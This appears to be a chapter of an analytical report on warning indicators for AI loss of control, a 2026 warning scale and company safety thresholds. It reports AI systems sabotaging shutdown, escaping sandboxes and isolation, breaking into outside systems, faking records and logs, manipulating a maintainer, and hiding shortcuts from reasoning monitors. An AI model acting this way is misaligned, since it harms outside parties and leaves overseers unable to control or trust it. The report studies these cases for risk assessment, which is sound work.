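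| Indicator | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursuing other goals while appearing to comply |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable users or weak oversight, or working with other AI systems to get around human control |
| Deception | Systematically creating false beliefs in people, through false statements or omissions |
| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement |
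| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access, permissions, data or human help beyond what the operator allowed |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing a goal that matched the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually losing alignment over repeated use and updates |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that all seven had appeared by February 2026. In 2025 a coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions to change nothing, then created over 4,000 fake user records to hide the loss. In experiments by Palisade Research, a group that tests AI for dangerous behaviour, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs.

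Some of the other cases are much weaker. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues illustrate goal misgeneralisation with an analysis of over 7,700 AI-generated files, which found security flaws in about 12% of them. People write insecure code too, and without a rate for human programmers, the figure fits an error-prone tool about as well as it fits a system with the wrong goal.

### Reading a list once every item is lit

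If an item on the list is ticked once any model has deceived someone, the tick is certain whether or not a catastrophe is approaching, because that has already happened. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count all seven behaviours on the list as seen, so no new release can change the list. Yet they also write that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control does not yet exist.

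The behaviours are still worth watching if the analyst tracks how often they occur, how severe they are and in which model, rather than whether they occur at all. In September 2026 Anthropic published results for eight of its models in simulated tests. One test was a hacking exercise that could not be solved within the permitted limits. Another set of tasks required the model to probe or break out of its sandbox, the isolated environment it was working in.

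| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

A yes-or-no checklist would mark all eight models the same for harmful actions, but the rates of those actions distinguish them. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a new model is as reckless as Mythos 5 or closer to Mythos 5.1. A single harmful run in the hacking exercise has a likelihood ratio of 82/33, or about 2.5. Four harmful runs out of five have a ratio of about 10, if the runs are independent.

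These rates are better for comparing models in the same test than for predicting how often any of them will cause harm in use. The ranking depends on the test, since Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox more often than any other model but did fairly well in the hacking exercise. The automated auditor that ran the simulations was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, and in every run with a severely harmful action, the model had correctly written that something about the situation was fake.

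### The warning scale

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues combine the indicators into a scale that also takes account of where the behaviour occurs and what harm it does.

| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2, medium | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings on the same indicator. Behaviour in deployment remains sporadic |
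| 3, high | Several production incidents with a consistent pattern, two or more indicators in the same system, or growing frequency, sophistication or coordination |
| 4, severe | Widespread production incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm, or systems that operate outside their intended limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms have failed, corrective measures do not work and harm occurs at scale, or a system pursues misaligned goals with cascading effects on critical infrastructure |

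They took no position on the level at the time. Events soon provided a test.

### The break-ins of 2026

Between July and September 2026, several organisations disclosed that AI models had entered real outside systems during security tests. The largest case involved Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on hacking exercises, many of which could not be solved as intended. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, discovered a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the exercise would be scored. Roughly 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

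OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) noted that none of the agents alerted the company. Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models.

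On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents it had found in a review of 141,006 test runs, and it added a fourth in September. In all four, the company had told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Mythos 5 published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed. Opus 4.7 mistakenly treated a real company as the exercise's fictional target, downloaded its users' data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into an outside system and stopped once it identified the target as real. An early version of Opus 4.6 repeatedly tried to abandon an impossible task before breaking into an outside system.

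The UK's AI Security Institute reported another case on 4 August, in which a Claude agent invented online identities and used them to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) treats this case separately because the British testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

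### Which level the wording supports

The Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank behind the scale, chose Level 2. Its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (6 August 2026) explains that it did so because the behaviour had moved from testing into production systems and because the cases shared one indicator, unauthorised resource acquisition.

The wording of the scale supports at least Level 3. The incidents meet all three of that level's conditions, so it does not matter whether meeting one would be enough. Models from different developers behaved similarly in separate tests. The institute itself found two indicators in the Hugging Face case and three in the British one: unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation. The behaviour had also become more sophisticated, since earlier OpenAI models had given up at the same barrier.

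A reader could still defend Level 2, because "production" may mean a product in customers' hands, and these models were taking tests with their usual safeguards switched off. The incidents were also rare at Anthropic, which searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. The argument from rarity fits the Hugging Face case badly, because over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in.

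Another careful reader could arrive at Level 4. One of that level's conditions is three or more indicators in a single case, which the British incident meets on the institute's reading. But the scale separates several of the conditions with semicolons, so it is unclear whether a case must meet all of them. If it must, the incidents do not reach Level 4, because they were not widespread. The evidence of strategic concealment is also mixed. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained falsified records of the agents' own actions, but these were small trials, and the agents wrote that they wanted to fool an automated scorer, not people. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. The scale joins the condition about undermining safety mechanisms to the others with "and/or", so that condition may be enough to place the Hugging Face agents at Level 4,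 since they escaped their isolation and worked on ways to falsify their logs.

Level 3 is therefore the safest reading, though there is a reasonable case for Level 4 in the Hugging Face incident. Level 5 cannot apply because Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion. Careful readers can end up two levels apart, which is a serious weakness in a scale meant to guide responses.

A scale based on harm gives a less alarming result. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) sorts events by severity and persistence. "Deviation" covers harm too small or too brief to matter at national level, "bounded" loss of control covers great damage that people can contain, but only with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent. All the known break-ins would count as deviations because this scale measures the harm, which was modest, rather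 than the behaviour that caused it, which was more serious.

### Whether earlier assessments had pointed to this

Anthropic had found milder versions of the same behaviour in pre-release tests. Claude Fable 5 had rationalised price-fixing in a simulated business, and Claude Mythos Preview had recklessly searched for user credentials. The company still concluded that its audits had given it no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tested a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. A reader of the published assessments could have predicted the type of failure, but hardly its scale.

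One internal signal was lost in noise, much as Wohlstetter described. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra exercises that reward a model for respecting boundaries. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found that version more usable. Anthropic released it and now thinks leaving out the exercises was a mistake.

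The evidence about OpenAI is more indirect. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites media reports that someone had warned OpenAI that its training approach could lead to incidents of this kind. OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. OpenAI had never released the research model that did most of the damage, so outsiders had no launch at which to examine it. The closest public warning came from the institute behind the warning scale, when two of its authors argued in April that Mythos Preview was mainly a loss-of-control concern.

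The evidence also arrived at very different speeds. GPT-5.6 went public on 9 July, in the middle of the incident. Twelve days later, OpenAI and Hugging Face named it as one of the models involved, well within the 30-day window for a real-time reading. Mythos 5 had been out for 51 days when Anthropic disclosed the model's break-in. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into an outside system in January, and Anthropic found out in August.

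### Two explanations of one break-in

Even after the disclosure, Anthropic's first diagnosis was wrong. In July it described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had often written that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew this account and blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning the models interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing. The table applies Heuer's method to Mythos 5. The ratings are judgements based on Anthropic's experiments, in which researchers replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence.

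| Evidence | The model made an honest mistake | The model was reckless |
|---|---|---|
| It wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation | Fits | Fits |
| It kept attacking when researchers made the systems look more real | Fits poorly | Fits |
| Other copies, shown the same outputs without the earlier context, more often took them for a real system | Fits poorly | Fits |
| It stopped when it had unambiguous proof that the systems were real | Fits | Fits less well |

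The July diagnosis relied on the first row, which does not discriminate between a model that sincerely believed in the simulation and one that was looking for an excuse, because both would have written the same words.

Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of replays, and in 67% when given added proof that the business was genuine. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and an explicit prohibition cut it to zero. For this model, the response to a lack of permission would have been a far more informative indicator than whether it recognised a real target.

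### Indicators that training can spoil

A model's written reasoning is one of the most convenient places to look for warning signs, but its value depends on how the developer trained the model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes an accidental test of this. During one training run, Google mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, which would have looked like a large improvement to anyone monitoring the reasoning. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A model can avoid such a penalty by behaving better or by writing less about what it is doing, and training rewards both. Google gave the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

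Suppose that a monitor finds open talk of shortcuts in 80% of models that often take them and in 20% of models that rarely do. A clean result then has a likelihood ratio of 20/80, or 0.25, for the hypothesis that the model often takes shortcuts, so it is fairly reassuring. If training halves both detection rates, to 40% and 10%, the monitor reports fewer problems, but the ratio for a clean result rises to 60/90, or 0.67, which makes a clean result much less reassuring.

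Reasoning can mislead a monitor without any such penalty. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in the Mythos 5 incident, because the model wrote about being in a simulation and the monitor wrongly concluded that nobody was at risk. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Reasoning helped with the internal research model, which the monitor caught only because the model had written about the harm it was causing. An analyst should therefore check reasoning and actions separately, and find out whether the developer has trained against either.

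### Measurable indicators in safety frameworks

Developers could make this work easier by publishing precise indicators. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the nonprofit SaferAI, checked how far they do this. It scored 12 developers' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

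The study defines a key risk indicator as a measurable proxy for the level of risk. Eight of the 12 developers scored 10% or less for setting numerical thresholds on such indicators. Most relied on phrases like "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". OpenAI was a partial exception. Its threshold for AI that improves itself was a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months.

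Ten of the 12 also scored 10% or less for tracking risk outside their own models, such as attackers' growing skills or the falling cost of getting dangerous help from a model. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%. This tracking matters for a real-time reading because the same test result can mean more risk when more attackers can exploit the model. None of the 12 scored above 10% for setting numerical targets for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks, and none committed to a process for discovering kinds of risk that nobody had listed.

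Stelling and colleagues scored only what the frameworks commit developers to, so a company with careful internal practices but a vague framework would score badly. The scores also depend on judgement, and in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the version of its policy that they assessed. The missing numbers are still a problem for outsiders, because nobody can estimate a likelihood ratio for "meaningful uplift" before knowing what would count as observing it.

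### Keeping or dropping an indicator

An analyst can test a candidate indicator before a release in six steps:

1. Write down the node it bears on, and the most plausible innocent explanation for the same observation.
2. Define the observation so that two people would agree on whether it had occurred, and check that someone will be able to report it within 30 days.
3. Estimate how probable it is if the node is going to come true and if it is not, and calculate the ratios for seeing it and for not seeing it.
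4. Check it against earlier models. If nearly all of them would have shown it, replace its presence with a rate or a change in severity.
5. Ask whether the developer could change the result through training without changing the behaviour behind it.
6. Look for overlap with indicators already on the list, and drop the weaker one if two nearly always appear together.

The table compares a strong and a weak indicator for the same node. The node occurs if, within a year of a model's release, its agents break into an outside organisation's systems without permission and the developer takes more than a day to notice. The analyst initially gives this a 20% probability. All the probabilities are illustrative.

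| | Strong indicator | Weak indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Outside evaluators find that the model attacks a system it knows to be off limits in at least 5% of runs | The system card describes at least one case of deception in testing |
| Probability if the node comes true | 50% | 98% |
| Probability if it does not | 10% | 95% |
| Likelihood ratio if seen | 5 | 1.03 |
| Likelihood ratio if not seen | 0.56 | 0.4 |
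| New estimate if seen | 56% | 20.5% |
| New estimate if not seen | 12% | 9% |

If the weak indicator is absent, the estimate falls to 9%. But by these figures that would happen in only about 4% of releases, and a developer could also cause it to be absent by testing less or publishing a shorter system card. On the variance measure used earlier for conditional trees, learning the strong indicator's result removes about 17% of the uncertainty about the node, compared with about 0.3% for the weak one.

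The analyst may be able to make the weak indicator useful by measuring the change from one model to the next. For example, the probability of finding that the model deceives its testers at least twice as often as its predecessor on the same test might be 40% if the node comes true and 20% if it does not, a ratio of 2. That indicator would be worth keeping, at least until the developer starts training on the test.

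## Setting triggers in advance, and how company thresholds have worked

An indicator becomes a trigger once someone promises to act on it. A developer that commits in advance to restricting any model that attacks off-limits systems in 5% of test runs will find it harder to decide, after months of expensive training, that 5% is tolerable. Anthropic published the first safety framework built on such promises in September 2023. Eleven other companies had followed by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund of the AI governance research group GovAI. Models have since triggered several thresholds, in most cases before anyone knew whether the model had the capability in question.

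### The four parts of a trigger

The promises are if-then commitments. If a model has a certain capability, certain safeguards must be in place, and if necessary the developer will delay deployment or further development until they are. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) calls the capability a tripwire. One example is the ability to talk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. The developer of a model with that ability would have to make sure that customers couldn't easily get that help. A working trigger needs a capability threshold, an evaluation that detects it, a safety margin and a required response.

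Karnofsky reserved thresholds for capabilities that might arrive fairly soon and could do enormous damage, meaning some real chance of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing over $10 billion. AI-assisted fraud might not qualify, because banks could improve their defences after the first incidents. He also left out dangers that a developer can remove cheaply, since nobody needs an elaborate commitment to do something easy. Five of his six candidates were abilities that people could misuse:

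- guiding a non-expert to a chemical or biological weapon
- helping a moderately funded state programme to build far more damaging ones
- making professional persuasion much cheaper
- greatly strengthening such a state's hacking operations
- finding or exploiting valuable software flaws much faster

The sixth was the ability to automate AI research or speed it up dramatically.

The evaluation is often the weakest part. In 2024 most tests, such as answering questions about pathogens, were far easier than the dangerous tasks they stood in for. Passing one therefore left open whether a model was dangerous, although a model that failed was probably harmless. Karnofsky proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. In one, the model would have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon of concern. A model that passed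 might still lack the real-world ability, but nobody would have a practical way to check, so the developer should assume that the model may well be capable. Tests that are easier to run are useful if failing them is strong evidence that the model would also fail the limit eval.

A safety margin allows for capabilities that grow between one test and the next, and for users who get more out of a model than its testers did. Anthropic's first policy set the margin at a factor of six in effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms. Its tests were supposed to give warning before models came within a sixfold scale-up of the danger. According to the policy's online history (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted in October 2024 that it had not designed its tests in one domain to do this, and that its techniques could not predict the margin with confidence.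 Anthropic dropped the figure and asked for informal estimates instead. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six.

The required response can be anything from a published report to a halt in training. A developer does not need to be sure that a model has crossed the threshold before acting. Suppose a model with the capability would have a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, and safeguards would remove the risk. The safeguards are worth up to $1 billion if the developer is certain that the model has the capability, and up to $200 million if it thinks there is a 20% chance that the model has it.

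### Precautionary ratings in 2025 and early 2026

Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May 2025, was the first model for which Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. The threshold for these safeguards is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. In one trial reported in the model's system card, people who used the model to plan how to acquire a bioweapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people who had only the internet. Anthropic decided it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it did not conclude that it had. The company added classifiers that block dangerous requests, access controls for trusted users, bug bounties and tighter security for the model's weights.

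Eight days before the launch, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard it was about to apply so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the danger came from many people using an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause than theft, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. The argument is plausible, but when a company changes a requirement just before it takes effect, outsiders can't easily tell whether it was fixing a mistake or making the requirement easier to meet.

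Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, wrote in February 2026 that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk had been high, even after a well-funded randomised trial. The trigger was meant to detect that risk, and it had led to safeguards nine months earlier. He also thought the policy had made Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak, because it got many teams with other priorities to cooperate.

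OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and a model rated Critical needs them during development as well. In June 2025 OpenAI described the testing and security it was preparing as its models approached High in biology. The following month it gave that rating to ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a computer, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice do severe biological harm. OpenAI gave its first High rating in cybersecurity to the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. It again called the rating a precaution, because it had no definitive evidence that the model could automate a cyberattack from start to finish.

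In all three cases the developer acted because it could not show that the model was below the threshold. That is a sensible way to decide on safeguards, but an analyst who treats the rating as proof of the capability will overestimate how far the pathway has advanced.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from tests that were only days old. A model reaches the Critical level if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

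OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limited network access. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its models because of the model's hacking ability.

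The threshold caused only part of the slowdown. OpenAI separately paused training for two weeks to strengthen isolation and monitoring after its agents attacked Hugging Face, an incident that did not involve Astra. It held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August.

By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra ran its own code on the target far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and with much less output. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led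 tests, it escaped the sandbox of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to get from an ordinary user account to full control.

This is strong evidence of an unusual ability, but it does not quite meet the definition, which requires success against "many" critical systems. The published examples cover browser software and one operating system, so OpenAI had to judge whether a model that can defeat a few very difficult targets can defeat many others. Its judgement seems reasonable, though a company with the same results and more to lose might have said only that it "cannot rule out" the ability.

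OpenAI named two pathways that its safeguards had to cover. In the first, malicious people use Astra to attack well-defended systems. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for help with such attacks more reliably, and in its jailbreak tests Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves about one attempt in twelve for the classifiers and monitors to catch. Accounts that OpenAI considers risky get refusals on a wider range of topics. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work.

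In the second pathway, Astra itself does harm that nobody asked for, which could happen inside OpenAI before any release. To prevent this, OpenAI relies on alignment training, backed by classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop it. The most direct evidence comes from a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the exercise its agents had been working on and put them in a simulated environment where a model could attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. With production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted that off-limits infrastructure in 56% of runs, and Astra did so in none.

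The difference is large, but OpenAI built the test after studying how the earlier agents had failed, and it had strengthened its alignment training in the meantime, so Astra may have improved more on this failure than on others. A score of zero also doesn't rule out a low rate of attempts. A model that makes no attempts in 50 runs could still have a true rate of about 6%, at 95% confidence. The result also applies to only one version, and the next one, the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, regressed on safety.

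Astra went on sale on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. Its release was consistent with the framework, which allows OpenAI to release a Critical model once it judges the safeguards sufficient. The threshold delayed the launch and limited access to the most dangerous functions.

### A threshold for AI research that kept changing

Anthropic's threshold for AI research concerns the runaway acceleration pathway. It has been much harder to define than the thresholds for weapons or hacking, and the company has reworded it four times.

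| Version | Date | What counts as crossing the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | A model can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Lower level (AI R&D-4): a model can do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. Upper level (AI R&D-5): a model can dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | A single level: a model can compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one |
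| 3.1 | April 2026 | As in 3.0, with a clarification that AI capabilities must advance twice as fast, not that researchers must be twice as productive |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or progress doubles, plausibly in large part through automation, and seems likely to accelerate further |

The lower level was the first to become hard to apply. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that confidently ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. If a model crossed the level, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from a model with misaligned goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway,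 and METR (2026) found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly. Two weeks after the February statement, version 3.0 removed the lower level and the requirement to write an affirmative case.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines doubling the rate of progress as making two years' worth of progress in one year. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) at double the rate. To meet the threshold, progress must be twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Steady progress does not count, even if Anthropic believes progress would have slowed badly without AI. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to capture the onset of dramatic self-improvement and "has proven difficult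 to operationalize".

### What METR found

Outsiders mostly know about this threshold through METR, which has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In the first report under the new policy, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. In May METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample, coarse answer options and a doubtful framing, and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could considerably speed up research well before fully automating it.

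METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the original report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. Readers outside the company were in a worse position because, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes, the report relied heavily on internal test suites and monitoring that they could not see.

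The public version of the next report, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), said that AI was accelerating research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called an overall factor above two plausible, although Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but it hid how close the estimate was to the threshold.

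METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) points out that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

METR also made its own measurement. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on released and unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval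 of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate also varies with the method used to analyse the benchmarks, from 1.1 to 2.9, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. METR suggested that the drop to 1.4 may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

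METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. If the contributions simply add up, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and progress without it would be at about 1.2 times the old pace. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

A threshold of two is poorly suited to a quantity that the best-placed outside evaluator can only estimate as between 1.5 and 2.8. Improvement on tasks with clear answers is also only part of what the policy means by aggregate capabilities. AP's (2026) summary, that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, omits the restriction to such tasks.

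Readers cannot check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers speed up. Anthropic's powers over METR's work have varied. The company could have vetoed publication of METR's review of the August report's section on misalignment, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that it redacted nothing and that they did not change any of their conclusions.

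### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November 2026, five days after METR's assessment, in a filing for its stock-market listing. It based the determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner compared three versions of the filing. In the first, from 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, the company added that this had happened before and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. The third version contained the determination. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, where version 3.4 was still the current policy.

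In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic had said that the model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the card covers one model and the filing covers the company's future progress. An analyst who looked only at the release would have missed the filing, which was the more important of the two.

Anthropic could make such a determination because its policy covers an expected doubling as well as an observed one. This restores something like the safety margin it gave up in 2024. Benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for a clear trend will react late. But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement. Zinner notes that the filing omits the names of the future models and the size and date of the expected acceleration, and METR lists forecasts for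 future models among the material it could not publish.

The required response is fairly mild. Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats from people or models. It also plans systematic alignment assessments, and internal testing good enough to find more jailbreaks than its bug-bounty participants do. None of this requires a pause. The policy promises a delay in two situations. The first is if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. The second is if it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have one can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic's own protections are weaker. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November that the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. Both situations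 will be rare while that remains true.

It is also unclear whether every duty linked to the threshold now applies. For example, Anthropic must commission a full external review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold. If only future models cross it, that duty may not apply yet.

### Whether version 3.0 weakened the trigger

The mild response comes from version 3.0, which removed the language implying that Anthropic would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. It also moved the most demanding safeguards, such as protecting model weights from theft by states, into recommendations for the whole industry. The old policy already had a clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones, but the new version made this dependence on competitors much more prominent.

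Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued that the old thresholds had created the wrong incentives. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that within two years its models would be capable enough to need protection against state-backed thieves. He saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing or nearly pausing, perhaps for years. A company in that position has a strong reason to conclude that its models are still below the threshold, which makes its risk assessments worse. Williams and Freund describe the same incentive and think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow.

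Critics replied that the pause was the whole point of the policy. Some said that Anthropic employees had told them repeatedly that the policy would bind the company even if it was later tempted to back out. They argued that if a company can rewrite a commitment as soon as it becomes inconvenient, whether it pauses depends on whether its leaders still want to. Karnofsky answered that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal of his, and that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change dramatically. But several critics had understood the promise as unconditional, and one wrote that many people had relied on it, even when making career decisions.

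Williams and Freund were also uneasy about the loss, because they expected an actual pause to alarm governments and the public far more than a report in which a company admits unacceptable risk while still selling the product. Other companies might copy the weaker commitments without the risk reports and public safety goals that Anthropic introduced alongside them.

Later events support parts of both arguments. Anthropic declared its research threshold met when doing so no longer implied a pause, as one would expect from the argument about incentives. OpenAI declared Astra Critical even though this delayed its most important product, so a company can declare a threshold met even when doing so sets it back. However, the delay lasted only weeks, and OpenAI could build the safeguards it needed. A company facing a pause of several years would be under far greater pressure to find that its model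 fell short of the threshold.

The critics' best evidence is the timing. Anthropic abolished the lower research threshold two weeks after saying that it was becoming difficult to rule out. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, one week before the date at which METR thought the models might plausibly have crossed the revised threshold. Anthropic still declared that threshold crossed in November, so the revisions were not simply a way to avoid ever declaring it, but they did change what the declaration obliged Anthropic to do.

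### Restraints that came from outside any threshold

Some important restraints in 2026 had no connection to a published threshold. For example, the US government requested limits on GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. An analyst could not have predicted these limits from the companies' frameworks. In August, officials were still working on a general procedure for reviewing models before release. Axios reported that companies did not yet know how long a review would take, and that the draft did not define key terms, including what counts as a state-of-the-art model.

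Anthropic's decision in April to give Claude Mythos Preview only to defenders also fell outside its thresholds. The company's policy covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings and automated research, but has no threshold for hacking. Version 3.0 had dropped the old policy's references to cyber operations, which it had listed only as a capability under assessment.

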